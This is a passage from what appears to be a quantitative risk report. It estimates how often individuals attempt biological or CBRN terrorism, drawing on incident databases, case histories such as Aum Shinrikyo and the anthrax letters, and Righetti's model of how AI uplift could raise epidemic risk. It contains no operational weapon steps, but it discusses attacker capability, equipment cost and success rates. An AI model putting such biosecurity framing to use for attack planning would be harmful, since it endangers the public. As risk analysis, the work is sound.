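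The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they treat the events as independent, when many of POICN's events came from a few campaigns. If the events had come in clusters of ten, the database would contain only about 52 independent observations, and the uncertainty in the first row would be 23% in either direction instead of 7%. That is still negligible compared with a factor of 280.

The last row depends more on judgement than the others do. Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to know how often an individual or a very small group would try to engineer a virus and start an epidemic. No public case fits that description exactly, so Righetti asked whether the people in past cases would plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon had one been within reach. A colleague, Rose Hadshar, reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons. She found one strong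 candidate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six weaker ones, including al-Qaeda, Islamic State and RISE, a group of American college students who planned in 1972 to kill most of humanity. She put the expected number of relevant cases between 1970 and 2024 at about 2.5.

Righetti treats this as roughly two events in 30 years, assuming that undocumented cases offset the ones that would never have turned to viruses. Hadshar's figures, taken literally, give 2.5 in 55 years, or 0.045 a year, which is about a third lower. A bigger problem is that most of Hadshar's candidates are organisations, some of them large. The rate for lone actors is therefore estimated mostly from groups, because there are so few individuals to count.

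A narrower definition builds a judgement about which attempts were serious into the count, where it is harder to see and dispute, so it is not automatically better. The success probability has to come from the same population as the rate, and the portal shows how much that probability can vary. An earlier version of the portal that Righetti used contained 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded.

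| Who tried, and for what | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, any CBRN weapon | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals, any CBRN weapon | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Everyone, biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals, biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

An analyst who applied the overall 45% to individuals seeking biological agents would more than double their apparent success rate. Success here means far less than a catastrophe. All ten individuals who succeeded obtained something that START classes as a biological agent, but for most individuals seeking biological agents, the agent was a toxin. Binder instead counts an event as a success if it reached an attack. By that measure, opponents of abortion succeeded every time and right-wing extremists succeeded in two of 22 cases.

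### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Even with a fixed definition, the best-known cases are hard to classify. Aum Shinrikyo worked on chemical and biological weapons between 1990 and 1995. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people. According to Ackerman and Jacome, they also experimented with anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera, Q fever and Ebola. Tucker counts ten attempts to release anthrax or botulinum toxin over cities, all of which failed.

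The cult's work could be counted as one attempt that lasted five years, or as ten failed biological attacks and several chemical ones. Authors also disagree about how far the biological work got. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, writes that the cult tried and failed to acquire biological agents, which would place the failure at an earlier stage than Tucker does. Ackerman and Jacome's account suggests why both descriptions are possible. The cult had microbes, but its strains were not virulent and its means of spreading them were crude.

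It is just as uncertain whether Aum was a capable actor. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, and anyone who had learned of the project in 1993 would probably have judged it very dangerous. But its ten biological attacks failed without any safeguard stopping them, so in hindsight Aum lacked the capability to carry them out. It was plainly capable of the sarin attack, which killed about a dozen people. Leitenberg describes the sarin as hastily produced, and a better-prepared attack might have killed many more.

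The anthrax letters raise almost the reverse problem. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. Ackerman and Jacome describe the spores as sophisticated and the delivery method as unsophisticated. Righetti says the suspected motive was to win support for an anthrax vaccine programme. If this is right, Ivins had most of the skill a mass killer would need, but probably no wish to kill thousands.

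A database of ideologically motivated events could reasonably treat Ivins as a criminal with a professional grievance and exclude him. Righetti nevertheless adds him to a short list of people whose crimes come closest to epidemic terrorism, because an insider with rare skills is one of risk analysts' main worries.

Adding or removing one case can decide the result in a count of two, though it barely affects the total in POICN. If Aum is one of Righetti's two cases, the counting rules alone could change the result substantially. Excluding Aum because it was an organisation would halve the rate, and counting its ten biological attacks separately would raise the total from two to eleven.

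### False alarms and missing plots

Hoaxes and false reports push the count up. Tucker reports that the FBI used to open about a dozen CBRN investigations a year, then opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998. About 80% concerned hoaxes. If that share held in 1998, about 36 of that year's investigations concerned something more serious, which is still three times the earlier annual total. Some well-known plots may never have existed. The Monterey team commissioned in-depth studies of seven historical cases, and two appear to be apocryphal, including a supposed plan by the Weather Underground, an American militant group, to contaminate city water supplies.

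Most other errors lower the count. A plot that the police stop early enters a public database only if somebody announces it. Righetti, citing an FBI document, notes that US states and cities don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes that they handle themselves. The authorities may also prefer to keep some cases quiet. In a talk that START summarised, Binder said that a high proportion of CBRN plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and few through informants, undercover officers and sting operations. Some of these encounters may have followed secret surveillance, and according to *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, the reason for a successful interdiction is often unknown. But if chance exposed many of the known plots, others probably went undetected.

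Abandoned plots are even harder to find, because nobody is arrested and nothing happens. Binder knows of only 32 in the whole database. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. One Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, then went back to chemicals before the police intervened. Binder thinks that other people who carried out conventional attacks may have considered CBRN weapons first and left no trace of it. These missing cases matter a lot for an attempt rate, because a person who worked on a weapon for two months and gave up has made an attempt by most definitions. Righetti found that only three of the 48 cases of individuals seeking biological agents were proto-plots, and considers that number implausibly low.

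The national figures support the same conclusion. In the United States, 49 of 125 recorded events reached the attack stage, compared with 42 of 52 in Iraq. Part of the difference is probably real, because insurgents in Iraq faced less interference than plotters in the United States would. But a failed plot in the United States often leads to a public trial, while one in Iraq may never be documented. Binder suspects that open courts and detailed press coverage are the main reason over a third of the individuals in START's separate database of CBRN actors operated in the United States.

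Estimates for ricin, a poison found in castor beans, give some idea of how large the undercount could be. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, from a list on Wikipedia, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that the true rate was over ten a year, more than 30 times as high. But they were guessing, and they were estimating how often people form the intention, which should be more common than incidents.

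Publicly known cases explain part of the gap. START's main database leaves out purely criminal events, and four of the five toxin attacks on US presidents since 2012 were criminal. Binder's team has begun a second database for such crimes. It has 71 events so far, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and the published percentages imply that about 20 of them involved ricin. About 62% of all the events were in the United States. If that share also holds for the ricin cases, the country had about 12 in ten years, or 1.2 a year, not counting any with an ideological motive. Public sources alone can therefore support a rate four times the one Righetti took from Wikipedia. The remaining factor of eight or more could come from cases the police never publicised, or from exaggeration by experts whose work focuses on ricin.

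The undercount may differ between kinds of attempt, so multiplying every row of the earlier table by 30 would be a mistake. Someone can begin a ricin project in a kitchen, on a whim, and most such projects are hopeless. Trying to make a virus takes more time, purchases and skill, so other people have more chances to notice. But a skilled person can more easily explain owning the equipment. The ricin figures show that an undercount of ten times or more is plausible for one kind of attempt, and nobody has comparable figures for the others.

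Leaving out criminals also removes some of the most lethal individuals. START's database of actors includes 12 people who, acting alone, each killed at least five others with CBRN materials. They killed 203 people in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. The new criminal database covers 71 events, 87% of them carried out by individuals, which caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. An estimate of how often people misuse dangerous technology has to include someone who poisons strangers to ruin an employer, even though that person isn't a terrorist in the usual sense.

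### Who pursues biological weapons

A study covering 1990 to 2016 merged POICN with other databases to compare terrorists who pursued biological weapons with those who didn't. It used logistic regression to estimate how much different characteristics raised or lowered the odds of pursuit. The type of actor (an individual or a group) and the actor's ideology mattered most. Pursuit was less common in countries with more ethnic divisions. It also tended to be less common in countries that scored higher on several measures of the quality of government, though this relationship varied.

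These results can't give an attempt rate, because they compare terrorists only with other terrorists. If one kind of extremist has five times the odds of another of choosing a biological weapon, that could mean 5% against 1%, or 0.05% against 0.01%, and the number of attempts would also depend on how many extremists of each kind there are. The finding about individuals is also weakened because the vast majority of the individual actors in the data came from the United States, where the records are best. This makes the effect of acting alone difficult to separate from the effect of being caught by American police.

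Evidence on education is especially relevant to AI because a chatbot might replace some of what a degree provides. According to Maryland Today, Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared extremists who had sought chemical or biological weapons with other violent extremists in the United States and found no evidence that education made a difference. START's current database of actors records the education level of 148 people and lacks it for the other 393. Of the 148, 105 had at least some undergraduate study. This suggests an unusually educated group, but news reports are more likely to mention a degree when it makes the story more interesting, such as when a chemistry graduate is found with a poison.

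### Waves and imitation

Pursuits averaged 18 a year, but the rate has also changed a lot over time. The number of events in POICN rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally fallen since about 2000. Binder reports that 2017 was the last year with more than ten. An estimate for the present would therefore start from ten a year or fewer, about half the long-run average. Some recent events may still be missing, since START's researchers often learn of a plot years later and have gone back as far as 2000 to fill gaps.

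Campaigns by Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017 produced most of the peaks in attacks. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency, and all the attacks recorded since 2021 have been in Ukraine or Russia. A forecast for lone actors should probably exclude the attacks during insurgencies, because an insurgent army that fires chlorine at soldiers has little in common with a lone actor at a laptop. Excluding them reduces the average from about eight attacks a year to fewer than five.

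Conventional terrorism also comes in waves. Righetti cites figures showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that about half were carried out by people inspired by a movement but with no link to it.

Some of the recorded incidents imitate earlier ones. The peak in chemical and biological incidents in 1995 consisted mainly of Aum's attacks and copycat attacks in Japan. In February 1998, the FBI arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, after he allegedly threatened to release anthrax in Las Vegas. His anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain, but the arrest received enormous coverage, and the first wave of anthrax hoaxes in the United States followed. Tucker thinks the coverage made anthrax popular with people who wanted to frighten others.

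Righetti also mentions studies that suggest contagion in suicides and public shootings. The evidence for contagion in serious biological plots is much weaker. Writing a hoax letter takes an afternoon, so a news story can lead to dozens within weeks, but few people would spend a year on a weapon because of something they saw on television. COVID-19 was the largest demonstration in a century of what a virus can do, but Righetti cites research finding that it did not seem to make biological weapons more important to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. That research provides little evidence about individuals who belong to neither group.

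It is also hard to tell whether a surge in recorded plots reflects more plotting or more policing. POICN's abandoned and foiled plots rose and fell one to two years after Islamic State's attacks did. Sympathisers abroad may have taken that long to follow the group's example, or the attacks may have frightened governments into looking harder and finding plots they would have missed before. Binder thinks the surges match periods of stronger enforcement. If so, the count could rise while the true number of attempts stayed flat. The same ambiguity will affect any count of AI misuse that depends on how hard someone looks.

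### Attacks on the scale of September 11

Some researchers study how the size of attacks varies instead of counting attempts. Large attacks are rarer than small ones, and if frequency falls with size in a regular enough way, data on small attacks can help estimate how often large ones occur. In 2013 Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this method to assess how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack in their data.

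Clauset and Woodard had records of 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007. Above about ten deaths, the sizes roughly followed a power law. Under a power law, the chance that an attack is at least as large as some size x falls by the same factor each time x doubles:

P(at least x deaths, given at least 10) = (x / 10)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α was about 2.4, so each doubling in size made an attack about 2.6 times rarer. The data contained 994 attacks with ten or more deaths. The formula gives each of these a probability of about 0.00039 of reaching 2,749 deaths, the toll used for New York. Multiplying by 994 gives an expected 0.38 such attacks over the four decades, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

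A small error in the exponent changes this chance a great deal. It would be 49% with an α of 2.3 and 20% with 2.5. Clauset and Woodard therefore refitted the model to many random resamplings of the data, and also tried two other curves under which very large attacks are rarer. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 35%, so an attack of that size was unlikely in any given year but not exceptionally unlikely over 40 years. They found a similar result using only attacks before 1999, so it didn't depend on including September 11.

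The calculation treats all 994 attacks as independent draws from a single distribution that stayed the same for 40 years and across every country, group and weapon. Clauset and Woodard checked several of these differences, including the type of weapon and the wealth of the country, and the estimate was fairly stable. A forecast also requires an assumption about how many deadly attacks there will be. If that number doubles, so does the expected number of very large attacks. The number is uncertain because past attacks came in waves.

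Like any count of completed attacks, the curve also reflects the effect of safeguards, because it leaves out foiled plots, however many there are.

The curve also can't safely be extended to the AI disasters that worry people most. For an attack that killed a million people, the same formula gives an expected number of 994 × 100,000^(−1.4), or about 0.0001 in 40 years, which is one attack in 400,000 years. That figure is reassuring only if such an attack would simply be a much bigger version of the ones in the data. Those were overwhelmingly shootings and bombings, whose death tolls are limited by how many people are nearby, whereas a contagious virus can keep killing long after its release.

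## Rates per person, from other violence to epidemic terrorism

Past plots are too few to give a precise rate, and a curve fitted to bombings and shootings can't describe a contagious disease. Analysts can instead multiply the number of people who could carry out an attack by the share of them who would try in a given year, which gives the rate of attempts by capable actors. Education statistics provide a rough idea of the number. The share is harder to find, but analysts can estimate it from other kinds of violence, such as mass shootings, that researchers have counted for decades.

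The rates are so small that they are easier to read per million person-years. A rate of one means that a million people would together make an average of one attempt a year. The homicide rate in the United States is 50 to 80 on this scale.

Early versions of the calculation assumed a rate instead of basing it on any count. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, multiplied the number of people able to end civilisation by the yearly chance that each of them does so. He took the number to be the roughly 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If N people each act with a yearly probability P, the median wait until one of them does is about 0.7/(N × P) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) sets P at one in a million and gets 3.8 years. An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos cites,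 assumed one in ten million, which makes the wait 38 years.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses biological risk as attack frequency × probability of success × harm, but it develops only the probability of success and gives no figure for attack frequency. The most explicit public attempt to estimate that frequency is Righetti's 2025 report, whose historical cases appeared in the previous section.

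### Six parameters

Righetti considers one kind of catastrophe, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model has six parameters:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

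People with the means are those who could afford the equipment, which he prices at $10,000 to $100,000. He estimates that they include about 150,000 people worldwide with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and 200 million others.

Laboratory success is the share of people who would succeed at the scientific work if they had the equipment and nobody interfered. Righetti puts it at 20% for the biologists, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else, though the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. These figures depend on how long people keep trying. From past terrorist plots and a survey, he estimates that about 32% of those who put in one month would put in three, and about 8% would last a year, so the share still working after t months is roughly 1/t. He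 checked this against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

Operational success is the share of those people who would also succeed in real conditions rather than an ideal laboratory, when suppliers may refuse to serve them and the police may notice them. Righetti uses 65% for the biologists and 26% for the other groups. His summary tables label these as the shares who would be caught or stopped, but the arithmetic works only if they are the shares who get through. The percentages are higher than for people picked at random because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined.

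These three parameters put the number of capable actors at 22,000 biologists, 100,000 science graduates and 49,000 others. Most of them don't currently know how to make a virus, but would succeed if they tried. The three groups add up to 171,000, but Righetti's total is 89,000, with a 90% credible interval from 23,000 to 405,000. The two totals differ probably because the group figures are averages, which a long upper tail pulls upwards, while Righetti's total is a median.

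For the last two parameters, Righetti gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic and puts the average toll at 2.5 million deaths, based on the record of natural pandemics. Running the model 100,000 times with random draws from each range produced a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

He expects further research to help least in estimating the share who try, although he thinks governments with private information might do better.

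### Who would try

Righetti counts someone as trying if they put at least one month of serious effort in a given year toward turning a virus into a weapon. This excludes people who tell a pollster that humanity deserves a plague, and people who would press a button to release one but would never do the work.

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought it exceptionally rare for anyone to want to start an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention or political change, which a bomb can achieve with far less work. An epidemic would also kill the attacker's own side, and according to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread. But some doomsday cults and extreme environmentalists do want mass death, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to worry about killing. Several experts thought an attempt once in a generation was plausible.

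Righetti uses several reference classes to turn these opinions into a rate. The closest is people who have pursued CBRN weapons. In about 30 years, 13 individuals on START's list sought a biological agent other than a toxin. At least half of those whose education is known had been to university, so he attributes 6.5 cases to science graduates. He assumes there were about 21 million science graduates throughout the period, which gives 630 million person-years and a rate of 0.01 cases per million graduates per year.

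Other ways of counting the same history give lower rates. Rose Hadshar's review of organisations yields 2.5 expected cases in 55 years, or 0.002 per million person-years. Righetti also reviewed 15 people with apocalyptic or similar motives, collected by Torres (2018), and judged that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates per 20-year generation would pursue an epidemic weapon if they could, which gives 0.001 to 0.007. In his main text, he justifies the figure of 0.01 by saying that two relevant cases in 30 years amount to two per 200 million person-years. But 20 million graduates observed for 30 years make 600 million person-years, so two cases give 0.003. The historical cases therefore support a rate between about 0.001 and 0.01, and the top of that range is reasonable only as an allowance for plots that never became public.

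### Comparisons with other violence

Righetti also looks at crimes that are easier to count and asks whether epidemic terrorism is likely to be more or less common. The rates below are his figures converted to a common scale.

| Event | One per | Rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicide attempts by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 3 million pilot-years | 0.33 |
| Serial killers, United States, 1980s | 3 million person-years | 0.33 |
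| Serial killers, United States, early 2010s | 20 million person-years | 0.05 |
| Mass shootings, United States, 1976–2018 | 12 million person-years | 0.08 |
| Mass shootings in public, United States, 1976–2018 | 66 million person-years | 0.015 |
| Plots to kill a US president since 1945 | 400 million person-years | 0.0025 |

The pilots are an interesting comparison because they are a skilled group who can kill many strangers at any time without buying anything. Righetti counts six attempts among about 333,000 commercial pilots, roughly the number in 2020. There were fewer pilots in earlier decades, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. A pilot needs only a few minutes of resolve, though, while someone building an epidemic weapon needs months of it. Righetti therefore treats the rates for pilots, mass shooters and serial killers as upper limits, and thinks the rate of epidemic terrorism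 is more than ten times lower than any of them.

He turns to presidential assassination for a figure close to his best guess, but the main text seems to misstate the rate. It gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million. The appendix uses the same 32 plots and an average of 175 million American adults to get one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because American adults have accumulated about 14 billion person-years since 1945, and the whole population about 20 billion, so 32 plots make a rate of roughly 0.002 per million person-years. The main text's rate would mean about 14 plots a year, or more than a thousand since the war.

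The corrected figure puts the assassination rate within or just below the range that the CBRN cases support, instead of ten times above those cases. Assassination plots are also undercounted, as Righetti says, but correcting for that should be a separate step with its own justification.

If epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than public mass shootings in the United States, its rate is at most 0.0015 per million. But Righetti finally adopts a rate of 0.03 for science graduates, which is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States, where they are four to six times as common as elsewhere. The comparison is a little unfair, because he counts anyone who tries for a month, while the shootings are completed attacks, and more people must plan a shooting than carry one out. But for a rate of 0.03 to be ten times rarer than planning a shooting, there would have to be about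 20 serious planners for every public shooting.

### From beliefs to actions

A different method, which doesn't use past plots, estimates how many people hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic and multiplies that number by how often believers act. Righetti, using a framework and data from Damon Binder, considers people who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, people who hate humanity or want to end suffering by ending life, and radical environmentalists who want a much smaller population.

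No census counts these people, so he compared the sizes of their online communities with those of mainstream movements that polls have measured. He estimated that they number a few hundred thousand Americans, many of whom may not be serious.

To estimate how often sympathisers act, Righetti looked at movements with better data. Among American Muslims who told pollsters that suicide bombing could be justified, about one in 6,000 joined a foreign jihadist group each year. About one in 22,000 far-right supporters of political murder took part in an attack or plot. Killings were much rarer, at about one per 115,000 jihadist sympathisers and one per 650,000 on the far right. He settled on a range from one in 6,000 to one in 600,000.

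With values near the middle of his ranges, the calculation for the United States goes as follows:

27,000 extremists × 1/60,000 who act violently in a year × 0.22 who choose an epidemic ≈ 0.1 attempts a year

That is about 0.0005 attempts per million person-years among the 210 million Americans of working age. The 90% interval runs from one attempt every 180 years to nearly two a year.

Righetti calls the method a lower bound because it leaves out people with no ideology. It would miss Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, and anyone who wants to kill on a huge scale and finds a reason afterwards. The estimate could still be too high, because no data support the assumption that 10% to 50% of violent believers would choose an epidemic over a gun or a bomb. If the share were 1%, the rate would fall by a factor of about 20. The rates of action also come from movements that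 have recruiters, leaders and places to go, which scattered misanthropes on the internet lack.

### The central estimate

Righetti adopts rates of 0.3 per million for biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Multiplying each group's rate by its number of capable actors gives the rate of capable attempts. The last column, which he does not calculate, applies the same rates to everyone with the means, whether or not they would succeed.

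| Group | People with the means | Capable actors | Rate per million | Attempts a year by capable actors | Attempts a year by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 | 0.045 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 | 0.60 |
| Others | 200 million | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| Total | 220 million | 171,000 | – | 0.010 | 2.6 |

A rate of 0.010 is one capable attempt per century, or a 1% chance each year. Righetti's 90% interval is 0.1% to 8%, which is a range from one attempt in a thousand years to one in twelve years. About two-thirds of the capable attempts come from biologists, who are a small minority of the capable people. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 0.3, which has no separate reference class. Righetti raised the biologists' rate based on interviews, a survey of forecasts and the case of Ivins.

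In the appendix, Righetti averages the evidence from past violence with the evidence from beliefs and concludes that one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year, or 0.001 per million, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.02. The main text's central rate for science graduates is 30 times higher, which is above that interval.

Part of the gap may come from the assassination figure. The main text gives 0.01 for CBRN cases and 0.1 for assassination plots, and the geometric mean of the two is almost exactly 0.03. Righetti doesn't say he combined them this way, but if he did, the corrected assassination rate would lower the result to about 0.005. The survey of forecasts, which gave higher figures than the reference classes, may also have raised his estimate.

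A capable attempt would occur about once in 600 years if all three rates were six times lower, and about once in 3,000 years if they were 30 times lower. The lower end of Righetti's interval is one in 1,000 years, so it leaves out some rates that his own appendix makes plausible. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, but a reader who wants a single number from the report should treat 1% a year as nearer the top than the middle of what the reference classes support.

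### Comparing the rates with the record

We can test the rates using the last column of the table, because an attempt counts even if the person making it would fail. At 2.6 attempts a year, there would have been about 79 in the past 30 years, but Righetti counts two. Even the 13 individuals START counts as having sought any biological agent other than a toxin amount to only about 0.4 a year.

Much of the gap could come from attempts that end early. Someone who loses interest after five weeks has made an attempt by Righetti's definition but would leave little trace. By the 1/t rule, only a twelfth of people who start an attempt would still be working on it after a year. If the public record included only those people, it would have about seven cases in 30 years instead of 79.

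Ordinary undercounting could explain the rest of the gap. After allowing for early dropouts, a factor of three or four remains, far below the 30-fold undercount that some experts suggest for ricin. But ricin is much easier to hide than a virus project that has lasted a year.

The rate for people without a science degree is also weakly supported. This group accounts for 2.0 of the 2.6 attempts a year, but Righetti's calculations from CBRN cases were for science graduates, and he had little basis for his figure of 0.01 for everyone else. Leaving the group out reduces the total to about 0.65 a year, or 19 in 30 years, but hardly changes the number of capable attempts, because the group accounts for only a twentieth of them.

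It may also be wrong to give able and unable people the same rate, since someone who knows they could never do the work has a good reason not to start. If unable people try much less often, the 2.6 is too high but the 1% could still be right. However, the reference classes describe whole populations, such as all science graduates or all American adults, so their rates are averages over a few people who could succeed and a vast majority who couldn't. An analyst who sets a higher rate for capable people than the reference class gives needs evidence of how much more willing those people are to try.

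The simplest explanation is that the rates are too high. Dividing them all by 30, as the appendix would suggest, gives 0.09 attempts a year by everyone, or 2.6 in 30 years. This is close to Righetti's count of two, but the match is weak evidence because the appendix's rate comes partly from the same cases.

So the public record is consistent with both a high rate with most attempts hidden and a low rate with most attempts known, but it limits which combinations an analyst can defend. Anyone who estimates 0.03 per million for all science graduates must also believe that these graduates made about 18 attempts in the past 30 years and that the public record missed most of them.

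### What AI changes

*Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out an argument from the writer Holden Karnofsky that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, and that AI could give the skills to those who want to use one but don't know how to make it. In Righetti's model, this means a higher chance that people without specialist training succeed in the laboratory.

Righetti's main scenario involves a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who complete a difficult laboratory task within three months would be ten percentage points higher with the system than without it. The system would also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He assumes no safeguards because he wants to find out what safeguards would be worth.

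In this scenario, laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists, and about tenfold for everyone else. The number of capable actors rises from 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti also doubles the rate at which graduates and others try, reasoning that more people will attempt something they expect to work, but leaves the biologists' rate unchanged. His estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% as a result.

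That sevenfold rise combines a change in ability with a change in willingness. He doesn't report their effects separately, but multiplying the central values in his tables comes close to his results and lets us estimate each one alone.

| Scenario | Attempts a year by capable actors | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 0.008 | 0.16% |
| More people willing, ability unchanged | 0.010 | 0.20% |
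| More people able, willingness unchanged | 0.034 | 0.69% |
| Both | 0.057 | 1.1% |

Greater ability multiplies the risk by a little over four. The number of capable actors grows elevenfold, but at unchanged rates their attempts grow only fourfold, because nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom try. Greater willingness then multiplies the risk again by about 1.65. Alone, it would have added only about a quarter, because most of the capable people who might have tried before the change were biologists, whose assumed rate was not raised. Biologists make about three-quarters of the capable attempts before the change and about a fifth afterwards.

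The total number of attempts would grow much less than the number of capable attempts. If willingness stayed the same, the total would remain at 2.6 a year while capable attempts quadrupled. With Righetti's doubled rates, the total would rise to 5.2 a year and capable attempts would rise sevenfold. Tracking only the total would miss most of the change, because AI's main effect is to enable more of the people who try to succeed. In principle, an attempt rate measured before AI could therefore remain useful if the analyst combined it with a new estimate of how many of those people could now succeed.

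The lower rates in the appendix would reduce the risk before and after AI. If every rate were 30 times lower, the chance of an epidemic would go from about 0.005% to about 0.04% a year. The ratio would still be seven, because an error shared by all the rates cancels out. Righetti's estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk is therefore more robust than his estimate of the risk itself, although it still depends on the laboratory figures and on the biologists' rate relative to everyone else's.

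### Whether people try more when success looks likelier

At least one case fits Righetti's assumption that willingness depends on the prospect of success. Aum Shinrikyo gave up on biological agents after repeated failures and turned to sarin.

The effect may not be strong. Many terrorists are not very strategic, and lone actors usually choose simple plots even when more destructive ones are available. Some attackers might also be drawn to an epidemic because it is difficult and unprecedented. Several of the specialists and forecasters who reviewed the estimate declined to raise the rate of attempts in the AI scenario, and one called it too speculative.

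The model's assumptions can at least be compared with one another. Righetti assumes that a biologist is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate, and about 50 times as likely to succeed if they do. If biologists try more often only because they are more likely to succeed, each doubling in the chance of success raises the rate of trying by about half. The AI scenario makes graduates 11 times as likely to succeed, which is nearly three and a half doublings, so their rate would then rise about fourfold. Righetti only doubles it. Applying the stronger response to all three groups would bring the annual chance of an epidemic to about 2%, twice his figure.

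But biologists may try more often for other reasons. They are more aware that such weapons are possible and have access to laboratories, and a few, like Ivins, may have professional grievances. An AI system that improves a graduate's chances of success would not give the graduate such a grievance. A fourfold rise is therefore better treated as a high estimate than as a correction, and assuming no rise at all is also defensible.

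The size of the response matters because the effects of a higher attempt rate and a higher success rate multiply. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An attempt rate of one per million would be more than 30 times his central estimate, so this is a test of the model and not a forecast.

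*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reaches a similar judgement without a numerical model. It uses the probability terms of British intelligence assessments to rate how AI might affect attempts, success and severity. It expresses more confidence that AI will raise the success rate than that AI will raise the attempt rate, but warns that the increases compound if they occur together.

AI can also increase the number of people who finish an attempt without making anyone more willing to start one. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI cuts that to three months. By the 1/t rule, the share of starters who persist long enough to finish rises from about 8% to about 32%. Four times as many people would finish, which would look to an outside observer like a surge in determination. In Righetti's model, this effect appears as greater laboratory success, so an analyst who also raised the attempt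 rate to account for it would count it twice.

Multiplying the number of capable people by a rate of trying also assumes that the number is fixed before anyone decides to attack. Sotos points out an exception, the person who acquires the skill in order to attack. That person's probability of trying is one, whatever the average for trained biologists. Such people have been rare partly because a doctorate takes years and few murderous intentions last that long. If an AI system could replace much of the training, the estimate would depend less on the number of trained biologists and more on the number of people who already want to cause an epidemic, which nobody has measured.

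## Cybercrime, where attempts are common enough to count

Cyberattacks happen every day, and many organisations track them. Security companies log hostile traffic, incident responders investigate break-ins, insurers pay claims and governments survey businesses. Nobody has a similar record against which to check Righetti's estimate of one capable attempt at epidemic terrorism per century. Cybercrime is therefore the kind of AI misuse closest to the nuclear case.

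Companies that model cyber risk already use a counterpart to the initiating-event frequency. In a widely used method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, threat event frequency is the number of times a year that an attacker acts against an asset in a way that could cause a loss. As in an event tree, the analyst multiplies this frequency by the probability that an attack succeeds. A company that expects 50 such attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, should expect one loss a year. The analyst can also split threat event frequency into how often attackers come across the asset and how often they then decide to act.

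Threat event frequency measures how often one target is attacked. A single gang that attacks 1,000 companies once each adds one event to each company's figure, so estimating how many people attempt attacks also requires counting the attackers.

### What the statistics count

Most published figures don't count attempts. Verizon's annual breach report separates incidents, in which an attack has compromised a system or its data, from breaches, in which data has definitely reached someone unauthorised. An attack that a firewall stops is in neither category.

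Surveys count only victims who noticed an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. The share had fallen because fewer small businesses identified phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving attackers access. Small businesses may have received fewer of these messages or been less attentive to them.

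The same report collects several other statistics, which differ enormously.

| Statistic | Figure | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attempts worldwide, 2022 | 493 million | Automated scans or individual emails |
| Attacks per organisation, early 2025 | 1,925 a week | Automated scans or individual emails |
| UK businesses that identified a breach or attack in a year | 612,000 | Businesses that noticed at least one |
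| Ransomware attacks worldwide, first quarter of 2025 | About 2,500 | Mostly successful attacks |

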